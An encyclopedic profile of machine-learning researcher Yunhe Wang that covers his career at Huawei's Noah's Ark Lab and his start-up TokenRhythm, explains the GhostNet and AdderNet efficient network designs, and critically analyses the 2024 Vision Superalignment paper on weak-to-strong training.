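# Yunhe Wang: career and research from Peking University to Huawei Noah's Ark Lab and TokenRhythm

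## Career: Peking University, Huawei and TokenRhythm

Yunhe Wang (王云鹤, born 1991) is a Chinese machine-learning researcher who works mainly on making neural networks more efficient. He spent about eight years at Huawei, the telecommunications and electronics company, where he rose from intern to director of its AI research centre, Noah's Ark Lab, and led work on Pangu, Huawei's family of large AI models. He left in March 2026 and is now chief executive of TokenRhythm (基元律动), a start-up that builds software for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools. Researchers know him best for GhostNet and AdderNet, two designs for efficient image networks. He is also the last-named author on a 2024 paper about superalignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their human supervisors intend when the systems are more capable than the supervisors.

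### Networks, compression and distillation

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a predicted label for what the photograph shows, through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A small image network has a few million of them and a large language model has billions, too many to set by hand. In training, a computer runs the network on images that people have already labeled, measures how far each output is from the correct answer (the true label), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Image networks are usually tested on ImageNet, a public collection whose standard version has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers mostly report top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's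 top-ranked label is correct.

Model compression means making a trained neural network smaller or cheaper to run while keeping most of its accuracy. An engineer can delete parameters that contribute little, or store each parameter with fewer digits. Another method, knowledge distillation, trains one network (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Given a photograph of a husky, a teacher might output 70% husky, 25% wolf and almost nothing for teapot. Those percentages hold information about which things resemble each other, and the bare label "husky" does not. In a common version, training minimises

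loss = (1 − λ) · H(true label, student output) + λ · H(teacher output, student output)

where H, the cross-entropy, measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the teacher counts. Normally the teacher is the larger and better network. The superalignment paper of 2024 reverses this and has a weak teacher train a stronger student.

### From Xidian University to Noah's Ark Lab

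Wang studied mathematics and applied mathematics at Xidian University and received his doctorate in intelligence science from Peking University in 2018. His supervisors were Chao Xu (许超) and Dacheng Tao (陶大程), a fellow of the Australian Academy of Science. The fullest account of these years is in a June 2026 Securities Times (证券时报) article about his start-up, *华为90后“盘古少帅”王云鹤开启创业，新公司天使轮估值达1亿美元*.

Wang was already working on compression as a student. His first conference paper, CNNpack (2016), compresses neural networks in roughly the way JPEG compresses images. The method rewrites a network's filters as sums of waves, groups similar filters, and stores the part each group shares only once, along with a small remainder for each filter. It then discards the weakest waves, which have little effect on accuracy.

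Ten other researchers publish under the same romanised name, some at schools of artificial intelligence in Tianjin and Changchun, so readers looking up this work may need to check the affiliation. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists the Huawei researcher separately as *Yunhe Wang 0001*.

He joined Noah's Ark Lab in 2017 while a doctoral student. The Securities Times describes him as the first intern of Huawei's Beijing branch. He graduated the next year and became an employee. His research suited Huawei, which sells phones and chips and can use networks that need little power. By June 2020 he was a senior researcher, and Huawei put him on the programme of an online European summit to talk about AI "at the edge", meaning on devices such as phones and cameras instead of in data centres. In 2021 he became head of the lab's Algorithm Application Department while continuing his research.

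In March 2025 he succeeded Yao Jun (姚骏) as director of the whole lab. Accounts differ on how much responsibility he had for Pangu. The Securities Times says he was in full charge of developing the models. Li (2026), in *Huawei Ex-Staff Draw Capital as AI Agent Startup Secures Angel Funding*, an article for the business news service Yicai, writes only that he "participated" in the work. Both say he led the release of Pangu 5.5 in June 2025 and attended the March 2026 open-source launch as project leader, which fits the Securities Times account better. His publications also support that account. Nearly all of them were about images until 2022, but in December 2023 he was first author of a paper on a Pangu language model, and in April and May 2025, just after his promotion, his name appeared on six technical reports with Pangu in the title. Some of those reports have dozens of authors, though,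 so they are poor evidence of what he personally did.

### The collaboration with Chang Xu

Through most of his career, Wang has written papers with Chang Xu of the University of Sydney. They first published together in 2016, before Wang had any post at Huawei. Chang Xu is easy to confuse with Wang's supervisor, Chao Xu, especially because both co-authored many of the same papers, including CNNpack.

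In January 2026, dblp listed 154 conference and journal papers by Wang. Chang Xu co-authored about 70 of them, including GhostNet and AdderNet, both from 2020. The collaboration was near its peak that year, when Chang Xu co-authored 18 of Wang's 21 papers. In 2025 he co-authored one of 16. The collaboration declined as Wang moved from image networks to language models, which suggests that their shared interest was always in vision.

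Some co-authors recur on papers by Wang and Chang Xu. Hanting Chen was first author of AdderNet, and Jianyuan Guo was first author of the superalignment paper. Yehui Tang wrote with Wang and Xu on pruning and on a successor to GhostNet. Yanxi Li and Minjing Dong each published several papers with them in teams of only three or four, which suggests joint supervision, although authorship does not establish who formally supervised whom. The order of names is a little more informative, because machine-learning papers conventionally list the senior researcher last. Xu is last and Wang second on GhostNet and AdderNet, while Wang is last on the superalignment paper.

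The two men worked on knowledge distillation throughout their collaboration. In 2018 they published a method for training small "portable" student networks. A 2019 paper covered the case where an engineer has the teacher network but no longer has its training images, perhaps because they are private. A third network generates artificial images to which the teacher gives confident answers, and the student trains on those. In 2023 they found that researchers had underrated the simplest form of distillation by testing it on small datasets. With more data and stronger variation of the training images, the more elaborate versions lost much of their advantage. The two were therefore already distillation specialists when the superalignment paper followed in February 2024.

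### Honors

Reports conflict on which of Wang's works received Huawei's internal "Top Ten Inventions" award. Li names GhostNet. The Securities Times names a different entry from the award's fourth edition, a high-efficiency multiplier and adder neural network that greatly increases computing power, and lists Wang as a main inventor. The adder network is probably the right answer, because the Securities Times account is more specific and gives the entry's title, while a reporter might have substituted the better-known GhostNet by mistake. Only Huawei's own list could confirm this.

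The Securities Times also credits him with more than 70 papers in leading venues and over 33,000 citations on Google Scholar. The paper count looks out of date or very selective, since dblp lists 154. The citation count is impressive for someone who finished his doctorate in 2018, although he shares nearly all of the citations with co-authors.

### Leaving Huawei

Wang confirmed his resignation on his WeChat feed on 28 March 2026, writing that he was reluctant to say goodbye after eight years. Eight days earlier, he had attended the event where Huawei announced it would open-source Pangu.

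It is unclear why he left. According to the Securities Times, people in the industry generally attribute his departure to disagreement over technical direction and to his own career plans, but the newspaper names nobody who holds this view and quotes no explanation from Wang. It also mentions a reorganisation of Huawei's cloud business in August 2025, which merged or abolished dozens of departments and folded the Pangu teams into other units. Outsiders saw this as a retreat from Pangu, but Huawei Cloud called that a misreading and promised to invest more in the models. The reorganisation came seven months before Wang resigned and may have contributed to his decision, but the timing is weak evidence of that. In July 2025, developers had also publicly alleged that one Pangu model was suspiciously similar to an Alibaba model, which the lab denied. No published account shows that this dispute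 led to his departure.

Others also left Huawei. Li counts at least ten specialists in AI, autonomous driving and chips who left over two to three years to start companies, and reports that investors were paying a premium for Huawei's engineering experience.

### TokenRhythm

TokenRhythm was registered in Shanghai on 8 April 2026, eleven days after Wang resigned. Wang is chief executive, and the chief technology officer is Kai Han (韩凯), formerly a chief researcher at Noah's Ark Lab. The two had published together since 2018, and Han was first author of GhostNet.

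In June, media reports citing unnamed insiders valued the company at $100 million after its first round of investment. The Securities Times reported that the company then planned to build a general agent platform for businesses, using Wang's experience in compression to keep computing costs down and make installation easier.

The investment firm 弘晖基金 (Honghui) led a second round in August. Reports differ on the amount. Sina Finance (新浪财经), in *王云鹤创业估值数亿美元，押注多模型Harness和Agent* (2026), gives tens of millions of dollars as the total raised to date, while Chen (陈) (2026), in *AI基础设施公司基元律动完成数千万美元融资*, attributes that amount to the August round alone. The Sina headline also values the company at several hundred million dollars, without a named source. The June reports called the first round "angel" funding, while the August reports call an earlier round, led by Granite Asia, "seed" funding. These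 are probably the same round.

By then the company had a clearer product, based on the premise that no single model will be best at everything, so a business needs software that chooses among them. TokenRhythm released a first public preview of OpenSquilla, an open-source framework for agents, in May. On 27 August it opened public testing of a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface. The service's router estimates how much ability a step requires and sends the step to a suitable model, a cheap one where possible. If that model fails, the system can pass the work to a stronger one. Like Wang's earlier work, this saves computation, but it does so by choosing between models rather than by making a single network more efficient.

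The routing also produces logs of which models failed at what and how others fixed the failures. In September the company used these logs, together with public data, to train its first model, NeoHorse-1, in versions with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. *王云鹤创业后交出首个模型* (NetEase 网易, 2026) describes the procedure. The company filters the logs for quality, for example by checking whether the user's goal was met and whether the agent recovered from its errors. It then trains the model on easy tasks before hard ones, using the router's estimates of difficulty. Part of the training is a form of distillation in which the student model first attempts a task and the teacher model then corrects the steps it took, so that the corrections fit the student's own mistakes.

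On ten tests that the company ran, this raised the smaller model's average score from 58.94 to 64.87, about level with an untreated 9-billion-parameter model. Teams from Tsinghua and Peking University worked on the methods, and the computing firm Infinigence AI (无问芯穹) supplied the hardware. TokenRhythm and Infinigence signed a wider agreement on 15 September. TMTPost (钛媒体) reported in *基元律动与无问芯穹就Token供给等达成战略合作* that the agreement extends their cooperation to pilot projects, finding customers and delivery.

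TokenRhythm released its next model, NeoHorse-1.5-Flash Preview, on 5 November 2026. It has 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active at a time, and is a further-trained version of Qwen3.8-Flash, from the same Alibaba family involved in the Pangu dispute. The previous NeoHorse joined the pool of models working on tasks, and the resulting logs helped train its successor, a process TokenRhythm calls recursive self-improvement. The term applies only in a modest sense, because the starting model is Alibaba's and the training signal is the difference between NeoHorse's answer and the combined answer of several leading models, so much of the improvement comes from outside.

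The gains are also uneven. According to company results reported in NetEase's *前华为盘古负责人王云鹤，创业做RSI，掏出1250亿参数智能体大模型* (2026), the new model scored 50.43 overall on Agents' Last Exam, a test of agent tasks, up from 41.20 for the original Qwen model it was built from. On writing whole code repositories from a description, the score rose from 44.24 to 50.16. But on the computing and mathematics part of Agents' Last Exam, it fell from 59.51 to 52.96.

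## GhostNet and AdderNet: neural networks that need less computation

### Why image networks were too costly for phones

ResNet-50, a standard image network of the late 2010s, has about 25.6 million parameters and performs about 4.1 billion operations to label one small photograph. Researchers usually count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. A graphics card that draws 250 watts can easily do this, but such a card doesn't fit in a phone.

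Almost all of the work is convolution. A filter is a small grid of numbers, often 3 by 3. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each number in the filter by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products. It then moves the filter along and repeats. The sums form a new grid, the feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. A layer applies many filters and so produces many feature maps, which become the input channels of the next layer. Every filter in that next layer needs a separate small grid for each channel. A layer that turns c channels into n feature maps of height h and width w, using filters of k by k, therefore needs

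n · h · w · c · k²

multiplications. With 64 channels in, 64 maps out, maps of 56 by 56 and filters of 3 by 3, that is about 115.6 million for a single layer.

CNNpack, from Wang's student years, reduced this computation in already trained networks. His "versatile filters" of 2018 instead derive several filters from one. A stored 5 by 5 filter contains a 3 by 3 filter and a 1 by 1 filter at its centre, and the network uses all three, so it gains two extra feature maps without storing more parameters. In ResNet-50, this reduced operations from 4.1 billion to 3.0 billion, while top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.3% to 74.5%.

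### GhostNet

GhostNet saves computation on feature maps in a similar way. Han, Wang and colleagues (2019) noticed in *GhostNet* that many feature maps inside a trained ResNet-50 look like near copies of one another, and they called these copies ghosts. They took three such pairs and trained a small filter to predict one map from the other. The errors were small, and a filter consisting of a single number, which can only brighten or dim the whole map, did almost as well as a 7 by 7 filter. Three pairs picked by eye are weak evidence about networks in general, so the case for the idea depends on the accuracy tests.

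If half the maps are near copies, it is wasteful to compute each of them from all the input channels. The Ghost module computes only n/s maps by ordinary convolution, where s is a whole number that the designer chooses. It then makes s − 1 ghosts of each map by passing a small d by d filter over that one map alone, and it keeps the original map as well, which gives n maps in total. The cost is

(n/s) · h · w · c · k² + (s − 1) · (n/s) · h · w · d²

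The second term has no factor c, which is why the ghosts are cheap. If both filter sizes are equal (d = k), dividing the ordinary cost by this one cancels n, h, w and k², and leaves

saving = s · c / (s + c − 1)

For s = 2 and c = 64, this is 128/65, or about 1.97, which cuts the layer in the example above from 115.6 million multiplications to 58.7 million. The reduction factor approaches s as the number of channels grows.

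The finished GhostNet saves less than this per module because it uses 1 by 1 filters for the ordinary convolution and 3 by 3 filters for the ghosts. For 64 channels, the full formula gives a reduction factor of about 1.75.

Han and colleagues tested the two settings on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, using an older network called VGG-16. The original network scored 93.6% with 313 million operations. With s = 2 and 3 by 3 ghost filters, it scored 93.7% with 158 million. Other filter sizes gave scores between 93.1% and 93.5%. Raising s to 5 cut the operations to 65 million and the score to 92.9%. A tenth of a point is ten of the 10,000 test images, so filter size hardly matters, but the slow decline as s rises looks real.

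On ImageNet, a harder test, ResNet-50 with Ghost modules scored 75.0% with 2.2 billion operations at s = 2, better than the versatile filters on both counts. At s = 4 it scored 74.1% with 1.2 billion. Han and colleagues describe this as a drop of only 0.3%, which is true of top-5 accuracy (whether the correct label is among the network's five best guesses), but top-1 accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

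GhostNet is a complete small network that follows the layout of MobileNetV3, Google's 2019 network for phones, but builds its blocks from Ghost modules. At the largest size compared, it scored 75.7% on ImageNet with 226 million operations, while MobileNetV3 scored 75.2% with 219 million. At two smaller sizes, it led by 0.6 and 0.8 percentage points with slightly fewer operations. These gains are modest, and GhostNet needs more storage, with 7.3 million parameters against MobileNetV3's 5.4 million at the largest size. As the image-reading part of an object detector, it matched MobileNetV3 with a quarter fewer operations.

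Operation counts don't include the time a chip spends moving data in and out of memory, so Han and colleagues also timed the networks on a phone. At about 75% accuracy, GhostNet took about 40 milliseconds per image and MobileNetV3 took about 45.

Wang is second of the six authors, and the corresponding author is Qi Tian, also of Noah's Ark Lab, which suggests that Wang contributed substantially but did not lead the work.

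### GhostNet's successors

Half of GhostNet's feature maps come straight from 1 by 1 filters, each of which processes only one position at a time, so these maps contain no information about neighbouring pixels. *GhostNetV2* (Tang, Han and colleagues, 2022), on which Wang is last and corresponding author, uses attention to address this. Attention is a mechanism that lets each position in an image draw on distant ones.

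Ordinary attention is slow on phones. When Tang and colleagues added a standard version to GhostNet, the number of operations rose by about a fifth, but the time per image on a Huawei P30 went from 31.1 to 72.3 milliseconds, because attention rearranges so much data in memory. In their own version, each position gathers information first from its column and then from its row. Since every position in the row has already collected information from its own column, the two steps cover the whole image. On a 56 by 56 map this takes about 350,000 links, compared with 9.8 million for linking every position to every other. GhostNetV2, which uses this method, scored 75.3%, against 74.5% for a widened GhostNet with the same number of operations. It took 37.5 milliseconds per image, which is still slower than the standard GhostNet.

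Han and Wang adapted the idea to different chips in *GhostNets on Heterogeneous Devices via Cheap Operations* (2022). The original design became C-GhostNet, for ordinary processors, and they added a second design for graphics cards.

*GhostNetV3* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) keeps the design of the finished network and changes how it is trained. Wang was last and joint corresponding author. During training, each filter has several parallel branches whose outputs are added together. Engineers can then merge the branches into one filter, so the network that runs on the phone is no bigger. The network also learns by distillation from a much larger teacher network that scores 86.5%.

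GhostNetV3 scored 79.1% with 269 million operations, compared with 76.9% for GhostNetV2 with the same number. The 2.2-point gain came from training alone and is more than four times GhostNet's original lead over MobileNetV3. The same training recipe also improved two rival networks, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2. Small differences between networks from different laboratories may therefore reflect the training more than the design.

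Liu and colleagues also tried a weaker teacher, which scored 77.4%. A student that learned only from this teacher's outputs reached 78.2%, perhaps only because it had a better training recipe. This is an early example in Wang's work of a student beating its teacher, an effect that the superalignment paper of the same year depends on.

### How the design fares in recent comparisons

Newer small networks have surpassed GhostNet's scores. *LSNet* (2025) presents a family of networks that score up to 80.3% with 1.3 billion operations. The smallest scores 74.9% with 0.3 billion, so even the original GhostNet still compares well on operation count, though designers have largely stopped optimizing for that measure.

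Fewer operations do not always make a network faster, as an iPhone test in *iFormer* shows. Zheng (2025) measured GhostNetV3 at 77.1% accuracy, with 0.17 billion operations and 0.99 milliseconds per image. RepViT, a network from 2024, performs more than six times as many operations (1.10 billion) but scored 78.6% and took only 0.85 milliseconds. A larger GhostNetV3 matched Zheng's own iFormer at 80.4% accuracy but took 1.49 milliseconds per image, compared with iFormer's 1.10.

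This is a serious problem for the Ghost module, whose whole advantage is fewer operations, but how serious depends on the chip. In *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?*, Shahriar (2026) timed nine small networks, not including GhostNet. The correlation between operation count and running time was 0.95 on an ordinary processor but only 0.27 on a graphics card. GhostNet's savings should therefore help most on cheap devices without an accelerator.

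iFormer combines convolution with attention, as did CMT, an image transformer (a network built around attention) that Wang co-wrote in 2022 with Jianyuan Guo, Kai Han and Chang Xu. CMT uses cheap per-map filters to shrink the grids that attention has to compare.

Accuracy comparisons by outside researchers are mostly unfavourable to GhostNet. In *Beyond ImageNet*, Zhang, Ding and Liu (2025) used the same procedure to train eleven small networks from scratch on seven image collections, each network having about 2.5 million parameters. On a combined score that rewards high accuracy and penalises inconsistency, GhostNet came eighth with 0.521, behind MobileNet at 0.706 and the winner, EfficientNet, at 0.962. It was fourth on a subset of ImageNet but second to last on photographs of indoor scenes, where it scored 41.3% and the best network 59.7%. This may be because recognising a room depends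 on how things are arranged in it and GhostNet captures relations between neighbouring pixels weakly, though the experiment did not test this. The small size also hurts GhostNet, which normally has at least twice as many parameters.

Two studies from September 2026 compared GhostNetV2, pretrained on ImageNet, with other networks. In *BarkNet-Lite*, a study of recognizing tree species from bark, it came last of ten networks, scoring 93.72% against 98.93% for the best. In *AgroVisNet*, a study of plant diseases, it came last of six small pretrained networks, but its score of 98.93% was only negligibly below the best network's 99.25%.

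Age alone does not explain these results, since Shahriar found that MobileNetV3-Small, from 2019, beat a small MobileNetV4 from 2024 on all three of his datasets. GhostNet is no longer a leading design, but it is a reasonable choice where arithmetic is the bottleneck, and engineers still build on it. For example, *GhostNetV3-Small* (2025) is a variant for tiny images.

### AdderNet

GhostNet performs fewer multiplications. AdderNet, probably the basis of Wang's "Top Ten Inventions" award at Huawei, removes nearly all of them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *AdderNet*, started from the fact that a filter measures how well a patch of the image matches a pattern. Multiplying and summing is one way to measure this. Another is to subtract the filter from the patch, number by number, and add up the sizes of the differences. This needs no multiplication, and circuits for addition are smaller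 and use less energy. The output is

Y = −(|x₁ − f₁| + |x₂ − f₂| + |x₃ − f₃| + …)

where the x's are the input values and the f's are the filter's numbers.

For the filter (2, 1, 4) and the patch (3, 1, 2), convolution gives 3·2 + 1·1 + 2·4 = 15. The adder version gives −(1 + 0 + 2) = −3, where 0 would be a perfect match. The two methods can rank patches differently. The patch (4, 2, 8), which is twice the filter, scores higher than the first patch under convolution (42) but lower under the adder version (−7), which compares the actual values and not just their pattern. Adder outputs are never positive, so the network rescales them after each layer. Rescaling takes some multiplications, but thousands of times fewer than convolution would.

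AdderNet was hard to train. A network learns from gradients, which give the direction and size of the correction for each parameter, but the gradient of an absolute difference is only a sign (+1, 0 or −1). A filter value that is far off is therefore corrected by the same amount as one that is almost right. For example, if a value starts at 0, should be 0.25 and moves in steps of 0.1, it rises to 0.3 and then keeps alternating between 0.2 and 0.3. Chen and colleagues replaced the sign with the difference itself, x − f (the input minus the filter value), so that the correction shrinks as the value gets closer.

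They also limited the gradients passed back to earlier layers to between −1 and +1, because these multiply along the way and can grow out of control. The filters' gradients were too small, because adder outputs vary widely and the rescaling that reduces this variation also shrinks the gradients. In the first layer of a small test network, the gradient was 0.0009, compared with 0.2261 in the ordinary version. They therefore gave each layer its own learning rate, larger where the gradient was smaller.

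On the simple task of reading handwritten digits, the network scored 29.26% with sign gradients and an ordinary learning rate. The layer-by-layer rates raised this to 97.99%, and adding the new gradients raised it to 99.40%, the same as ordinary convolution. On ImageNet, an adder version of ResNet-50 scored 74.9%, against 76.2% for the original, and the gap for the smaller ResNet-18 was 2.8 points. Hanting Chen and Wang are equal first authors on the paper, so Wang's part is clearer than on GhostNet.

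Two follow-up papers in 2021 strengthened the case for AdderNet. In *Universal Adder Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved that adder networks can approximate any continuous function, as ordinary networks can. In *Winograd Algorithm for AdderNet*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), with Wang as last author, adapted a known shortcut for convolution and cut the additions in one network from 3.39 billion to 1.72 billion.

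### Does AdderNet save energy?

Chen and colleagues gave no measured running times in the original AdderNet paper because they had no optimised code for adder layers on graphics cards. Wang, Huang and colleagues built AdderNet circuits on a reprogrammable chip for *AdderNet and Its Minimalist Hardware Design for Energy-Efficient Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Wang is joint first author with Mingqiang Huang of the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology.

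With 16-bit numbers, the adder design should save about 81% of the circuitry and energy. When running ResNet-18, it saved 48% of the power, drawing 1.34 watts compared with 2.57 for convolution. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to moving data between the chip and outside memory, which uses the same power in both designs. With a tiny network that fits entirely on the chip, the saving rose to 78%. These figures exclude about 14 watts that the board draws with either design. Including them, the saving is only about 7%, although a purpose-built device would waste less power.

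How much energy AdderNet saves also depends on how the chip stores numbers. *ShiftAddNet* (2020) reports that multiplication uses 31 to 196 times as much energy as addition for fixed-point numbers, which are stored like integers, but 4.1 to 47 times as much for floating-point numbers, the format in which Chen and colleagues presented AdderNet. The fast version of the adder circuit replaces each multiplier with two adders. In 32-bit floating point, according to Wang and colleagues, the two adders take up more chip area than the multiplier but use about half the energy.

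AdderNet is therefore worthwhile only with low-precision integers, where *ShiftAddNet* argued that its accuracy suffers. Wang and colleagues partly answered this objection by showing that their ResNet-18 stayed at 68.8% accuracy with 8-bit numbers. With 4-bit numbers, however, a small adder network fell to 87.57% on CIFAR-10, while its ordinary counterpart kept 89.54%. Subtraction causes this loss because it requires inputs and filters to share a scale, which wastes some of the few available digits, whereas multiplication works with different scales. *Energy awareness in low precision neural networks* (2022) also found sharp accuracy losses at low precision compared with other methods that avoid multiplication. However, it estimates that modern accelerators spend far more energy on arithmetic than on moving data, which would make AdderNet's savings larger than the ResNet-18 measurement implies.

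AdderNet is hard to use in practice because existing chips and software suit multiplication. *GhostShiftAddNet* (2021), which combines Ghost modules with additions and bit shifts, warns that addition-based networks can take longer to train and run. *EuclidNets* (2022) reports that the official AdderNet code trains about twenty times slower than ordinary convolution. Better code would narrow that gap, but graphics cards have dedicated circuits for multiplying and adding in one step, which an adder network does not use. Only companies that make their own chips, such as Huawei, could benefit, which excludes most users of image networks.

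## The vision superalignment paper: weak models teaching stronger ones

In the GhostNetV3 experiments, one student network outscored the weak teacher it had learned from. Wang and five co-authors had published a paper on this effect in February 2024, *Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen et al., 2024), as a contribution to superalignment. They trained strong image networks on the answers of weaker ones and proposed a new loss function (the formula that training minimises) for doing so.

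Guo and Hanting Chen contributed equally, and Wang is the corresponding author. Six people wrote the paper, so it is poor evidence of what Wang himself thinks about the risks of AI.

### OpenAI's experiment with weak supervisors

Developers train chatbots partly by having people compare answers and making the kind they prefer more likely. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human rater could reliably judge whether the code follows the user's instructions or is safe to run. The raters would make mistakes, and the model might learn to reproduce them.

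In 2023 there was no broadly superhuman model on which to study this, so Burns and colleagues used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They first trained a small language model on true labels. This weak teacher then labeled new examples, with many errors, and a much larger pretrained model trained on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on true labels. If it outperforms its teacher after training only on the teacher's labels, that is weak-to-strong generalization. They measured it by the performance gap recovered:

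gap recovered = (student with weak labels − teacher) / (student with true labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70%, and the same student with true labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students almost always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining, so the weak labels only have to bring it out. But students recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. This task is the closest to real alignment training, so the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on the effect.

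The OpenAI researchers also ran a small test on ImageNet. The teacher was AlexNet, an image network from 2012 that scored 56.6%. The students had already learned from unlabeled images, and the researchers trained only a final layer on AlexNet's answers. One student reached 60.7%, recovering 58% of the gap, and a larger one reached 64.2%, recovering 42%, so the effect was already known in vision. Guo and colleagues credit the OpenAI work in their introduction with results in language processing and reinforcement learning but leave out the ImageNet test. Their paper added a wider range of vision experiments and the new loss.

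### The two loss functions

A student that trains only on a weak teacher's labels may learn the teacher's mistakes. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a second term that reinforces the student's own best guess:

loss = (1 − α) · H(teacher output, student output) + α · H(student's guess, student output)

H is again the cross-entropy, and α sets how much the student's guess counts. In the language experiments, α rose from 0 over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the guesses mattered only once the student had begun to learn the task. With this loss, the largest student recovered nearly 80% of the gap to the smallest teacher, up from about 25%.

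An engineer has to choose α, and it is the same for every image. Guo and colleagues replaced it with a weight, β, that the computer calculates separately for each image:

loss = (1 − β) · H(teacher output, student output) + β · H(student's guess, student output)

β = exp H(student's guess, student output) / [exp H(student's guess, student output) + exp H(teacher's label, student output)]

The second formula is simpler than it looks. The cross-entropy with a single label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives that label, so its exponential is 1 divided by that probability. If p_max is the student's probability for its own guess and p_w its probability for the teacher's label, then

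β = (1/p_max) / (1/p_max + 1/p_w) = p_w / (p_w + p_max)

The student's guess is by definition its most probable label, so p_w cannot exceed p_max and β cannot exceed 0.5. β equals 0.5 when the student and teacher choose the same label.

Suppose the photograph shows a husky. The student gives husky 90% and wolf 5%, while the teacher gives wolf 60% and husky 30%. Then β is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, and the teacher's output gets about 95% of the weight. The loss pulls the student towards a blend of the two answers, 57% wolf and 34% husky, so training pushes a correct student towards the teacher's mistake. OpenAI's loss with α at 0.5 would give a blend of 65% husky and 30% wolf, with husky still the most likely answer.

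If the student were unsure, with 40% for husky and 35% for wolf, β would be 0.47. As printed, the formula therefore gives the student's guess more weight when the student is less certain, but never more than half. Guo and colleagues describe the reverse. They treat a confident student as more likely to be right and say that the weight lets the student prioritize its own predictions where appropriate.

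They may have swapped two terms by mistake when writing the formula. With p_max on top, β would be 0.95 in the husky example, which fits their description. They report that β reached 0.5 for more and more images during training, but either version would produce this, because both give 0.5 when the two networks agree. Their released code should show which version they ran.

The printed version could still help. It gives substantial weight to the student's guess mainly where the student and teacher agree or nearly agree, and answers that two networks agree on are more likely to be correct. Raising the student's confidence in those answers is sensible, but it does not help a strong student override a weak teacher.

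The new loss still has one adjustable setting, the temperature, which evens out the probabilities before the calculation. At a temperature of 4, β in the husky example rises from 0.05 to about 0.33. Guo and colleagues found that changing the temperature affected accuracy less than changing α did, so the new loss needs less careful tuning.

### Results with and without true labels

The experiments fall into two groups that address different questions. In one, the student trains on both true labels and the weak teacher's output. In the other, it trains only on the teacher's output.

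When the student also trains on true labels, a weak teacher usually helps a little. The main student on ImageNet was ViT-B, a vision transformer pretrained on the images without labels. It scored 83.53% after training on true labels alone and 83.86% with a ResNet-50 teacher added. On CIFAR-100, the 100-category version of CIFAR-10, gains ranged from 0.55 to 2.06 percentage points. The new loss was most useful when the teacher was very weak. With MobileNetV2, which scored 66.85%, as the teacher for a ResNet-50, plain distillation lowered the student's score from 80.43% to 78.64%, while the new loss raised it to 80.98%.

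Some of the other tests are less convincing. On CIFAR-10 with deliberately corrupted labels, the new loss did not improve top-1 accuracy. In two tests of learning from a few examples, the weak teacher scored higher than the student trained without it, so these tests did not involve weak supervision.

Only the second group resembles superalignment, where the supervisor's flawed judgments are the only labels available. The table shows top-1 accuracy in percent for these tests. Its last column uses the formula to calculate how much of the gap the new loss recovers.

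| Teacher and student | Teacher | Plain distillation | OpenAI's loss | New loss | True labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | | | | | | |
| ResNet-50 → ViT-B | 80.36 | 82.32 | 82.38 | 82.51 | 83.53 | 68% |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | | |
| ShuffleNetV1 → WRN-40-2 | 72.40 | 76.45 | 76.37 | 76.66 | 77.20 | 89% |
| ShuffleNetV2 → ResNet32×4 | 74.44 | 78.27 | 78.81 | 79.04 | 79.90 | 84% |
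| ShuffleNetV1 → ResNet32×4 | 72.40 | 77.92 | 78.25 | 78.48 | 79.90 | 81% |
| MobileNetV2 → VGG13 | 66.85 | 72.13 | 72.51 | 72.93 | 75.26 | 72% |
| MobileNetV2 → ResNet-50 | 66.85 | 73.32 | 74.48 | 74.67 | 80.43 | 58% |

In every row, the student scores well above its teacher but below what the student scores when trained on true labels. Guo and colleagues say in their abstract that their method beats fine-tuning a strong model on the whole dataset. This is true only in the first group, where the student learns from a teacher as well as from the whole dataset with its true labels.

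Most of the improvement comes from weak-to-strong training in general, not from the new loss. Plain distillation recovers 62% of the gap for ViT-B, compared with 64% for OpenAI's loss and 68% for the new one. The difference between the two losses is 0.13 percentage points of accuracy, or 65 of the 50,000 test images. The new loss beat OpenAI's in every comparison in the paper, so luck is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single result this small.

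On CIFAR-100, as the gap between the teacher and the student trained on true labels grows from 4.8 to 13.6 points, the share of it recovered falls steadily from 89% to 58%. Five pairs of small networks are too few to establish a general rule, and Burns and colleagues found the opposite trend on language tasks but a similar decline on chess puzzles. The decline is still a concern because superalignment involves very large gaps, and the method worked best here on small ones.

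These percentages may also be too high. Burns and colleagues split their language data in half, so that the teacher labeled examples it had not trained on. Guo and colleagues mention no such split. They follow the set-ups of ordinary distillation, in which the teacher labels the same images it learned from. If they did this too, the teacher had already trained on the correct labels, and the labels it produced were probably more accurate than its test score suggests.

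### Tests by other researchers

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) compared the new loss with OpenAI's on ImageNet, using AlexNet as the teacher and averaging over ten runs. Plain training on the teacher's labels gave 66.83%, the new loss 67.88% and OpenAI's loss 68.26%, so the new loss still helped but no longer beat OpenAI's. On two language-model tests with product reviews, both losses did worse than plain training, which recovered 31% and 53% of the gap. The new loss recovered 18% and 23%, and OpenAI's 17% and 27%.

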